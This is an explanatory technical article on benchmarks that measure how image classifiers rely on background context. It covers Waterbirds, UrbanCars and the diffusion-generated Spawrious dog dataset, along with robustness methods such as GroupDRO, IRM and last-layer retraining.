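# Diffusion-generated image benchmarks with controlled spurious correlations between class and context

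## How a benchmark can measure reliance on context

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The label is the object's class, such as corgi, gull, or fire engine. The background and any other objects in the picture are the context. Designers usually want the label to depend only on the object. But a network learns from example photographs in which some objects often appear in the same surroundings, so it can score well by recognizing the surroundings.

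Researchers build benchmarks to measure how much classifiers rely on context. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric for ranking methods. In a diffusion-generated benchmark, a text-to-image diffusion model produces the images from written descriptions. The designer decides which contexts each class appears with and how often, trains a classifier on that mixture, and tests it on a different mixture. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the classifier was relying on context.

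### Spurious correlations

The standard illustration of reliance on context comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on such photographs can classify nearly every training image correctly by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The link between cows and pasture is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training images but does not define the class and may fail at test time. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

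Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The scenery is a spurious cue if the task is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the scenery is the relevant cue and the plumage is spurious. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, while others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class.

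Using context is not always a mistake, and people do it too. In *Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated dog pictures, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call a context cue harmful when it alone can make a model predict a class whose object is not in the image.

### Why ordinary training picks them up

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average error over all n training images as small as possible:

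$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for image x moves away from the correct label y. The procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The formula does not distinguish objects from backgrounds, so on every image where the two rules agree, a rule that predicts the label from the grass lowers the sum as much as one that predicts it from the cow.

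A network can end up using the pasture even though the animal predicts the label on all the training images and the pasture only on most of them. This is partly because green is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, and ERM tends to favour whatever is easier. *Navigating Shortcuts* adds that a context cue can be less noisy than the object, and that a very large network may memorize the few images where the context does not predict the label. Training error then falls to zero although the network has not learned the object properly.

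According to Bell and colleagues, the harm a spurious correlation causes should depend on how often class and context occur together, how easily the model can learn the context, and how hard the class itself is to learn. The last two depend on the model as well as the data. For example, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit a correlation between label and colour, however strong it is.

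### A worked example

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on pasture and 50 in the desert, and 1,000 of camels, 950 in the desert and 50 on pasture. The correlation strength is the share of a class's training images that show its paired context, here 95%. Each of the four combinations of class and context is a group. The two groups of 50 are called minority groups because they are rare in training and break the correlation.

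A background-only classifier receives the scenery with the animal blanked out and answers "cow" for pasture and "camel" for desert. On test images with the same mixture as the training images, it gets all the typical pictures right and all the exceptions wrong, so its average accuracy is 95% (1,900 out of 2,000). Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0% because it misclassifies every cow in the desert. If the tester reverses the pairing, so that 95% of cows stand in the desert and 95% of camels on pasture, its average accuracy is 5%. The table compares it with a classifier that ignores the scenery and recognizes the animal correctly 90% of the time in every group.

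| Test | Background-only classifier | Animal-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, same mixture as training | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the pairing reversed | 5% | 90% |

Comparing the two classifiers on average accuracy would favor the wrong one. The background-only classifier's 5% accuracy on reversed data is also far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier that had failed to learn the task would score near 50%, so a score well below that means the classifier is following a cue that now predicts the wrong class. At correlation strength ρ, the background-only classifier scores ρ on matching data and 1 − ρ on reversed data. At ρ = 50%, the background carries no information about the class.

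Trained networks fall between these two extremes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used ERM to train the same kind of network on three versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% at a correlation strength of 50%, 73.8% at 95%, and 38.4% at 100%, where the training set contained no minority images. The background-only classifier would score zero at both 95% and 100%, so these networks were using the bird as well as the background, in proportions that changed as the correlation grew.

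Worst-group accuracy can be noisy because rare groups are small. A test set of 1,000 images with the 95% mixture would contain only 25 cows in the desert, and a single error there would change that group's accuracy by four points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore gave Waterbirds a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They computed average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so two papers can report different averages for the same classifier if only one applies this weighting.

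### Methods that try to reduce the reliance

A robustness method is a training procedure meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. These methods need extra information, because a single set of labelled images doesn't show whether a model should learn to recognise the cow or the grass. Some use group labels, which record each image's context along with its class. Others use training environments, which are two or more training sets that differ in how class and context are correlated. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on pasture and 90% in another, perhaps because the second set of images comes from a different country. The change in percentage suggests that the link between cows and pasture is unreliable.

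GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It needs a group label for every training image. It also needs regularization strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, because a network with no training errors has nothing left to improve in any group. On CelebA, where the classifier sorts celebrity faces by hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO and ERM both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

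*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed software that the Spawrious experiments use. DomainBed has a second version of GroupDRO, which raises the weight of whole environments with large errors. This version needs only environment labels, but it is much weaker, because any weighted mixture of an 80% environment and a 90% one still has between 80% and 90% of its cows on pasture. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that guarding against the worst environment amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, which does not remove the spurious cue.

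Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is their own proposal. It looks for internal features of the image for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. It needs to know which environment each image came from, but not the image's group. Suppose the camels mirror the cows, with the backgrounds swapped. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, so the best way to use greenness differs between the two and the background doesn't meet IRM's criterion. The animal's shape does, because it gives the same answer in both. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows when rescaling the network's output would lower the error in any one environment. IRM may not find the right features in general, since *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture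 Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which it prefers an invariant predictor that generalizes worse.

CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty for differences between environments in the statistics of the network's features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for a labelled training set and an unlabelled set from the setting where the model will be used. They penalized the squared difference between the two sets' covariance matrices, which record how features vary together. DomainBed applies the penalty among the training environments and also matches the means, so it needs only environment labels. The cow example suggests why this could help. If cow and pasture are coded as +1 and camel and desert as −1, both the animal and background codes average zero in either environment, but their covariance is 0.6 at 80% pairing and 0.8 at 90%. The network can remove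 that difference by dropping the background from its features. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the distribution of the true cause may also change between environments, and matching distributions would then penalize the right feature.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer, the one that turns features into a label. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the network with ERM, then replace that layer with a new one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally common. Only the small set needs group labels, but it must include images of every group. DFR relies on ERM having already learned useful features. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their 95% and 100% networks birds on a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy was about 94% for both, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds and the last layer was giving the scenery too much weight.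 Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the benefit mainly to the balance of the small set. They found that retraining on images with the same group imbalance as the training set did not improve on ERM.

All of these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that researchers choose by accuracy on held-out images, the validation set. If that set has the same mixture as the training images, the choice will favour the background-only classifier, for the reason the table shows. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a loss of over 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers without group labels select by average validation accuracy. A validation set with group labels avoids this, but the labels are extra information, so a comparison is unfair if only some methods have them. Tuning also matters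 for the baseline. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned nine methods in the same way on seven datasets, ERM performed as well as the best published methods, although most of those datasets do not have a designed link between class and context.

### From a prompt to an image

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes how, at each step, a network takes a noisy image and a numerical encoding of the prompt and predicts the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and repeats the denoising step many times, until an image that fits the prompt remains. Stable Diffusion, which generated the Spawrious images, does this in a compressed representation to save computation, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which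 compute, for every word, a map of the image regions it should influence. According to *Training-Free Location-Aware Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), a region where the map for a word is high will probably show the thing that the word names. The experimenter can therefore write a prompt with one blank for the animal and another for the place, and fill the two independently. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so any group can be as large as the design requires.

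Collections of found photographs do not let researchers create more examples of rare combinations of class and context. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they assembled its images themselves, but they note that they had no way to produce more images for the rare groups in CelebA. An image generator can produce images for rare groups, but it does not always follow the prompt. Lynch and colleagues found that theirs sometimes left out the dog, so they had to filter its output before using it.

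## Waterbirds and UrbanCars: objects pasted onto backgrounds

Waterbirds dates from 2019, three years before the release of Stable Diffusion. To control which animal appeared in front of which background, researchers at the time had to cut the animal out of one photograph and paste it onto another. Waterbirds became a standard test of robustness methods, and in 2023 UrbanCars extended the technique to two context cues at once. The weaknesses of these composite datasets help explain why later researchers turned to generated images.

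### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues took bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which covers 200 species, and backgrounds from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They divided the species into waterbirds, such as albatrosses, and landbirds, such as the groove-billed ani, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

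In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the four groups of bird type and background differ greatly in size.

| Group | Training images | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers but describe the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water. Landbirds are in fact the larger class, making up 76.8% of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would be right on about three quarters of them. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.

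The Waterbirds validation set is balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it so that they could compare methods with stable settings. They noted that in practice the validation set might be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. Methods scored on Waterbirds can therefore be tuned on a more balanced validation set than many practitioners would have.

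### UrbanCars adds a second cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* because a real photograph usually contains several cues that could mislead a classifier, while Waterbirds has only one. The classifier must sort cars into urban ones, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country ones, such as trucks and vans. Each picture has a car in the center, a scene behind it, and another object on the right. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are farm animals. The cars come from Stanford Cars, the scenes from Places, and the objects from LVIS, a collection of photographs with outlined objects.

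UrbanCars has 4,000 training images in each of its two classes. The background and the added object each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of a class's images (3,610). In 4.75% (190 images) only the background doesn't match, in another 4.75% only the object doesn't match, and in 0.25% (10 images) neither matches. The four combinations in each class make eight groups, which are equally common in the validation and test sets.

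Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the rarest combination, in which both cues point to the wrong class. To separate the effects of the two cues, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls from its level on the training mixture when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. With ERM, a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer image network) scored 97.6% on the training mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were, to 28.4%. That is well below chance, so the network was mostly following the context on those images.

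### Reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on the other

Li and colleagues then gave GroupDRO labels for only one of the two cues. This is realistic, since nobody has a complete list of the misleading cues in a large photo collection.

| Training method | Accuracy on training mixture | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
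| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Background labels reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds from 15.3 points to 4.2 but more than doubled the drop for unusual objects. Object labels had the opposite effect. DFR showed a milder version of the same pattern. With background labels alone, its drop for unusual objects rose from 11.3 points to 13.6.

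On the worst group, the images where both cues mislead, GroupDRO with background labels raised accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5%. A researcher who looked only at that group could easily miss that the network now relied on fire hydrants and cows much more than before.

The dataset's design suggests why. In each class, 200 images have an unusual background, and GroupDRO gives them extra weight when their loss is high. But 190 of those 200 show the usual object. The object predicts the class 95% of the time in every group GroupDRO uses, so relying on it lowers the loss of all four groups.

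Methods that work without group labels can have the same problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, treats the images this network misclassifies as minority-group examples, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. Which cue JTT corrects depends on when the first training stops. After one pass through the UrbanCars training set, an ERM network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the first network had one pass, JTT reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points and raised the drop for unusual objects to 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 points for unusual backgrounds and 5.3 for unusual objects.

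Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Last Layer Ensemble. It makes extra training images by swapping backgrounds and objects between classes, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of swap. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The method reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the training mixture. But the designer has to know in advance which kinds of cues are misleading.

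Ordinary photographs provide weaker evidence for the same trade-off. In ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test photographs raised an ERM network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, which slightly reduced the network's reliance on texture but raised the watermark's effect from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures. The UrbanCars evidence is much stronger because its designers could fix both correlations and test every combination.

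### Objections to composites

Pasting produces arrangements that a camera would rarely record. The UrbanCars program scales every added object to fit a square a quarter as wide as the image, so a cow and a parking meter appear about the same size beside the car. Light and perspective may not match either. *DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) criticizes the "poor composition quality" of a training method that recombines pieces of photographs, though not Waterbirds itself. Every image in Waterbirds and UrbanCars is a composite, so signs of pasting do not in themselves reveal the class, and comparisons between groups remain fair. However, a network may not rely on a pasted background as much as it would on a real one, and scores on composites alone cannot show whether it does.

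Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that the standard sets are too simple. Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups, and networks learn the misleading cues in them very early in training. The researchers built two harder sets with four classes each. SpuCoAnimals has eight groups of ImageNet photographs, showing landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. SpuCoSun has 16 groups. Its classes are types of scene, and the misleading cue is an object that a diffusion model adds to the image.

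They trained more than 5,000 models with eight robustness methods and ERM. The best worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on UrbanCars, but only 70.1% on SpuCoAnimals and 69.9% on SpuCoSun. Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most five points on the four-group sets, nearly ten on the eight-group sets and 18 on SpuCoSun. One possible reason is that each class in SpuCoSun has three minority groups, and GroupDRO weighted them very differently although they were the same size. This cannot happen on Waterbirds, which has one minority group per class.

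The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of groups or classes because, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, changing either one also changes other properties of the data. They also started from a different pretrained network on their own datasets, to avoid testing on images used in pretraining. ERM's average accuracy was 75.8% on SpuCoAnimals and 97.8% on Waterbirds, so the classes in SpuCoAnimals may simply be harder to tell apart.

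SpuCoSun has two versions that differ in how early networks learn the cue. One shows a golf ball in most recreational scenes, and the other shows a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the single object and 55.8% with the varied ones, because its brief first round of training identifies minority images less well when the objects vary. SPARE, a similar method, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%, but a third, EIIL, did slightly better with the varied objects. These results support the complaint that Waterbirds favors methods built around cues that networks learn first, although it does not apply equally to all of them.

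Simple rebalancing also removes much of the difficulty of Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report a baseline that discards training images until all four groups are the same size and then applies ERM. The smallest group has 56 images, so at most 224 of the 4,795 remain. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ERM on the full set and 91.4% for GroupDRO. Joshi and colleagues rebalanced by drawing equal numbers from each group during training and reached 88.1%, compared with 85.7% for GroupDRO in their own results. They write that rebalancing beat GroupDRO on every dataset, but in their CelebA results GroupDRO was slightly ahead, at 89.4% to 88.6%.

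Discarding images to balance the groups works less well on UrbanCars. The smallest groups have ten images each, so a balanced set has only about 80. When Li and colleagues tried this with labels for both cues, accuracy on the training mixture was 71.1%. Rebalancing also needs group labels and at least some minority images, so it is not a general solution, although it works well enough on Waterbirds that a complicated method has little room to improve on it.

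A further objection is that nearly all work on Waterbirds starts from a network trained on ImageNet, whose features already do well on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues kept those features fixed and fitted only a new last layer on about 500 balanced validation images, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Ordinary training (ERM) on all 4,795 images of the skewed training set gave only 74.9%. Fitting a new last layer to the ERM network raised its accuracy to 92.9%, so training on the Waterbirds images had improved the features, but only by about four points.

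Results fell sharply without ImageNet pretraining, to 6.9% with ERM and 53.9% after Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the network's last layer. Waterbirds is too small to teach a network much about birds, so a high score mostly shows that a method can make good use of features learned elsewhere. This is less true of CelebA, where ImageNet features with a new last layer scored 73.1%, compared with 88.3% when the network had also trained on CelebA.

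### What composites do better

In a composite, the object is cut from a real photograph along an outline called a mask. The mask shows exactly which pixels came from that photograph, even where the cut was rough. A prompt does not guarantee that the generated image will contain the object.

Kirichenko and colleagues had saved the birds and backgrounds separately, so they could show networks the birds on plain grey and the scenes without birds. A network's output for a composite was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and adds the results in the last layer, which helps explain why replacing that layer works so well.

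They also reversed the task, using the same pictures to classify the background with the bird as the spurious cue. At a correlation strength of 95%, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% for the usual task. When the training set contained no minority images, it was 36.1%, compared with 38.4% for the usual task. The bird misled these networks about as much as the background did, so they had no special tendency to rely on backgrounds.

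Images composited from real photographs can still have wrong labels. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain some, and they left them uncorrected for comparability, as is common. Composites also inherit any copyright restrictions on their source photographs. The Places project does not own the copyright in its photographs, so UrbanCars is distributed as code that assembles the images, not as the images themselves.

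### Using diffusion models to repair the training data

Recent work uses diffusion models to add the images that a skewed training set lacks. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), a 2025 method by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, keeps the background of a training image and repaints the object. For example, it turns a picture of a waterbird on water into one of a landbird on water, which belongs to a minority group.

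The method first learns a new "word" for each class, a numerical code that leads Stable Diffusion to reproduce the look of 20 to 40 example images. It then picks the training images on which an ERM network has the lowest loss, because these usually come from majority groups. A segmentation program finds the animal in each image, and Stable Diffusion repaints that region using the learned word for the other class.

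Many of the repainted images are faulty, so DDB filters them with the same ERM network. It keeps an image only if repainting lowered the network's confidence in the original class and the repainted region contributes enough to the network's prediction of the new class. On Waterbirds, the filter removed 924 of 2,412 images, or 38%. DDB then retrains the network on the original images and the remaining repainted ones.

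DDB reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds, against 74.6% for ERM. Without the filter it scored 91.3%, and without the learned words 88.9%. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats usually appear with beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, DDB scored 81.2% and ERM 67.0%. On CelebA it scored 85.8%, below the 88.3% of DFR. DDB needs no group labels for the training images, but its designers tuned it on validation images with group labels.

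Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (July 2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do the reverse by keeping the bird and replacing the background. Their method uses one program to locate the bird and another to outline it. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model that fills in part of an image, then paints four new backgrounds for each image from fixed prompts, two showing water and two showing land. In the new images, the background therefore does not predict the kind of bird. Their copy of the training set has 4,756 images, 39 fewer than usual, and the new images bring it to 23,780.

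Contrastive learning then trains the network to produce similar internal features for two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds and different features for pictures of different birds. Next, the network trains on the class labels, first with equal weight for each group and then with GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on MetaShift.

The contrastive step made a large difference. When Yadav and colleagues gave the generated images directly to GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% they list for GroupDRO without them. New backgrounds alone did not help, even though they broke the correlation. The finished images are also cut-and-paste composites. To preserve the bird, the last stage of the pipeline pastes the original back over the generated background, using a slightly shrunken and blurred mask to hide the edge.

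### Where scores on Waterbirds stand

Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, but the best Waterbirds scores have hardly changed since. The table gives worst-group accuracy as four papers report it. Some of the figures come from earlier papers, not new training runs.

| Method | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | Joshi and colleagues, 2023 | Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2025 | Yadav and colleagues, 2026 |
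|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 85.7% | not listed | 91.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| DDB | | | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Background randomization | | | | 92.5% |

DFR's 92.9% in 2022 and DDB's 93.0% in 2025 are practically the same result, and there is little room for improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network reached only 91.9% even with no correlation between bird and background, so the remaining errors probably have more to do with hard or mislabelled birds than with the background.

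Differences of half a percentage point mean little. Each of the two waterbird groups in the test set has only 642 images, so if one of them is the worst group, the difference between 92.5% and 93.0% is about three images. With so few images, the uncertainty at this accuracy is about one percentage point.

Results for the same method differ more between papers than the leading methods differ from one another. Yadav and colleagues list DDB at 88.4%, 4.6 points below what its inventors reported, and ERM ranges from 70.8% to 80.1% across the four papers. Kirichenko and colleagues found an even wider range within their own experiments, where ERM's worst-group accuracy varied from 24.1% to 76.5% depending on settings such as the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters and the use of random cropping. A reported 20-point improvement over ERM therefore depends a good deal on how carefully the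 new method's designers tuned ERM.

UrbanCars left more room for improvement in 2023. Li and colleagues' ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of at most 28.4%, while Joshi and colleagues reached 56.8% with more extensively tuned ERM and 84.3% with the best robustness method.

### Why repairing training data is different from building a test

DDB and background randomization change only the training data. Yadav and colleagues state that they did not alter the validation and test images, so their Waterbirds score still comes from the 2019 composites. A diffusion model used this way cannot correct the wrong labels in the test set, add classes to it or raise the highest score possible on it.

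Errors in the images also affect the two uses differently. If a few repainted training images show a deformed bird, the network learns slightly less from them, and accuracy on the untouched test set shows whether the added images helped overall. A deformed bird in the test set counts as a classifier mistake even when the image has no correct answer.

DDB's filter would make a test set misleading. If Stable Diffusion generates a correct image of a landbird on water, but the ERM network classifies it as a waterbird with full confidence because of the water, the filter discards the image. In training, this loses one useful example, but in a test set it would remove the errors that the test is meant to count, and the network would look more robust than it is. The designer of a generated test set has to check images with a method that doesn't depend on the classifier being tested.

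Mixing generated and real images can also introduce a new spurious cue. Nearly all the images that DDB adds belong to minority groups, so a network could learn to detect any trace that Stable Diffusion leaves in the pixels. It could then rely on the background in untouched images and reverse its answer in repainted ones. DDB's 93.0% on test images with no repainted birds suggests that this did not happen much on Waterbirds. A benchmark that draws every image from the same generator avoids this problem because the trace appears in every group.

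## Spawrious: how the images were generated and paired

A single generator made every training and test image in Spawrious. The classifier must name a dog's breed (bulldog, corgi, dachshund or labrador), and each dog appears in one of six contexts (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow), which gives 24 groups. Lynch and colleagues released the dataset in 2023 and published it in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

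Lynch and colleagues saw two problems with the existing benchmarks. By their count, the best methods already reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, which left little room to measure progress. Those benchmarks also linked one context to one label, whereas in practice sets of classes often occur with sets of contexts. They give the example of animal photographs from a tundra and a savanna, which differ in both species and scenery.

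### Six requirements for a benchmark

Lynch and colleagues started from six properties that they thought a better benchmark should have.

| Requirement | Reason | How Spawrious meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-realism | Cartoons, sketches and corrupted images cause networks trouble that has nothing to do with context | Stable Diffusion makes photograph-like images |
| More than two classes | Lucky guesses are rarer | Four breeds, so guessing scores 25% |
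| Classes that look alike, with varied images in each class | The task is not trivial | Dog breeds, in several colours and poses |
| Detailed, realistic backgrounds | Plain or blank backgrounds are unlike real conditions | Six scenes, selected from dozens of candidates |
| Several training environments | Methods can look for what stays constant across them | Two environments in each version |
| Several difficulty levels | Researchers can judge whether a costlier method is worth its price | Easy, medium and hard versions |

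The idea of using dogs in Spawrious came from two subsets of ImageNet. Classifiers can easily tell apart the classes in Imagenette, but ImageWoof is much harder because it contains only dog breeds.

None of the six requirements covers label accuracy. Spawrious takes each label from the prompt, whereas a composite takes its label from a photograph that somebody had already classified. A Spawrious label is therefore correct only if Stable Diffusion drew the breed named in the prompt.

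### From prompt to picture

Each prompt names a single dog with its fur, breed and pose, then a location and a time of day, for example "one black dachshund running on a rocky mountain, sunset". A fixed string of style words follows, including "hyperrealistic" and "close up".

In the prompts, the dog's fur is black, brown, white or unspecified, and the dog is sitting, running or in no stated pose. The list of times of day has six entries: pale sunrise, sunset, rainy day, foggy day, and bright sunny day, which appears twice. Lynch and colleagues count 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 combinations, of which 60 are distinct. If they used all 72 equally often, a third of the images show a bright sunny day.

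Every breed gets the same 72 combinations of fur colour, pose and light in every location, so these attributes should not predict the breed as long as Stable Diffusion follows the prompt. Collections of found photographs rarely have this property because most breeds have typical colours.

In the code that Lynch and colleagues released, the location phrases specify objects as well as backgrounds. The desert has cactuses, the beach has a pier and the sea, the snowy landscape has a cabin and a snowball, and "dirt" is a park with puddles and bushes. A classifier that relies on the context may be using any of these objects, and the benchmark cannot separate their effect from that of the ground or the sky. The beach phrase also begins with "playing fetch", so a dog on the beach may be running or holding a toy more often than a dog in the jungle, even though the pose list is the same for both.

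Spawrious has a new dog in every image, whereas composites can show the same cut-out bird on both land and water. The dogs may therefore differ between locations in ways that nobody planned, and a drop in accuracy on new combinations of breed and location could come partly from these differences in appearance.

The code passes each prompt to Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022, and runs 100 denoising steps. It also supplies a negative prompt, which lists things the generator should avoid, including humans, cartoons, extra limbs, watermarks and the words "two" and "multiple". The released images are 224 pixels square, a standard input size for image classifiers.

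### What the caption filter checks

To filter out images in which Stable Diffusion had omitted the dog, Lynch and colleagues used a second network, ViT-GPT2, to write a short caption for each image. They kept only the images whose captions contained at least one of their keywords.

In the released code, the only keyword is "dog". The program splits the caption at spaces and looks for that exact word, so it accepts "a dog running on a beach" but rejects "two dogs on a beach". The filter therefore removes images without a recognizable dog and some images with several dogs.

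The caption filter does not check the breed, so if the prompt asks for a corgi and Stable Diffusion draws a terrier, the caption still contains "dog" and the image enters the dataset as a corgi. The filter does not check the location either, although a comment in the code describes a filter for both object and background. Adding the location to the keyword list would not fix this, because the program accepts a caption that contains any one of the keywords. With "dog" and "beach" on the list, an image of an empty beach would pass.

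The program generates four images at a time from one prompt and discards all four if any one fails or if Stable Diffusion's built-in safety check flags one as indecent. This wastes good images, since about 19% of batches would fail if 5% of images lacked a dog. But it does little harm to the dataset, because the replacements come from the same prompt.

The filter does not depend on the classifiers under test, which is one condition for a usable test set. But the captioning network is more likely to miss a dog that is small or half hidden, so the filter probably favors images where the dog is easy to see.

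### How good the images and labels are

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) ran SAM3, a segmentation model that marks the pixels matching a text description, on Spawrious. Given the prompt "dog", SAM3 failed to find one in fewer than 0.1% of the images, or at most about 150 if that share holds for the whole dataset. Most of these images did contain a dog, but it was tiny and hard to recognize without knowing that it should be there. So the caption filter worked, and nearly every image contains a dog.

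SAM3 did not confirm the breeds, but Roder and Schweighofer also tested CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP, which was not trained on Spawrious, assigned each image the breed name that fitted it best. These names matched the labels for 92% to 97% of the images in the six test sets. Three of those sets together contain each of the 24 groups exactly once, and the average agreement on them was 94.6%.

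Some of the remaining 5% will be CLIP's own mistakes, so the figure is not the rate of wrong labels. CLIP could also miss some wrong labels, because it and Stable Diffusion were both trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and may make the same mistakes about what a breed looks like. Agreement also varied by group, falling to 79.6% in CLIP's worst group.

The original experiments provide stronger evidence that the labels are consistent. Lynch and colleagues report that every method scored 98% to 99% on new images with the same mixture as the training images. In the many-to-many versions of the dataset, two breeds share the same backgrounds in training, so a classifier can reach such a score only by using the dogs themselves. Each of those training sets has eight groups of equal size. If a classifier got a fifth of one group wrong, as CLIP did, its overall accuracy could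 not exceed about 97.5%. Together, the three training sets cover all 24 groups, so this argument applies to every breed and location.

Dogs from a "corgi" prompt look reliably different from dogs from a "labrador" prompt, but this does not show that a breeder would call them corgis. For a test of reliance on context, consistency matters more than breed accuracy, although accuracy does matter for networks that have learned about corgis from real photographs.

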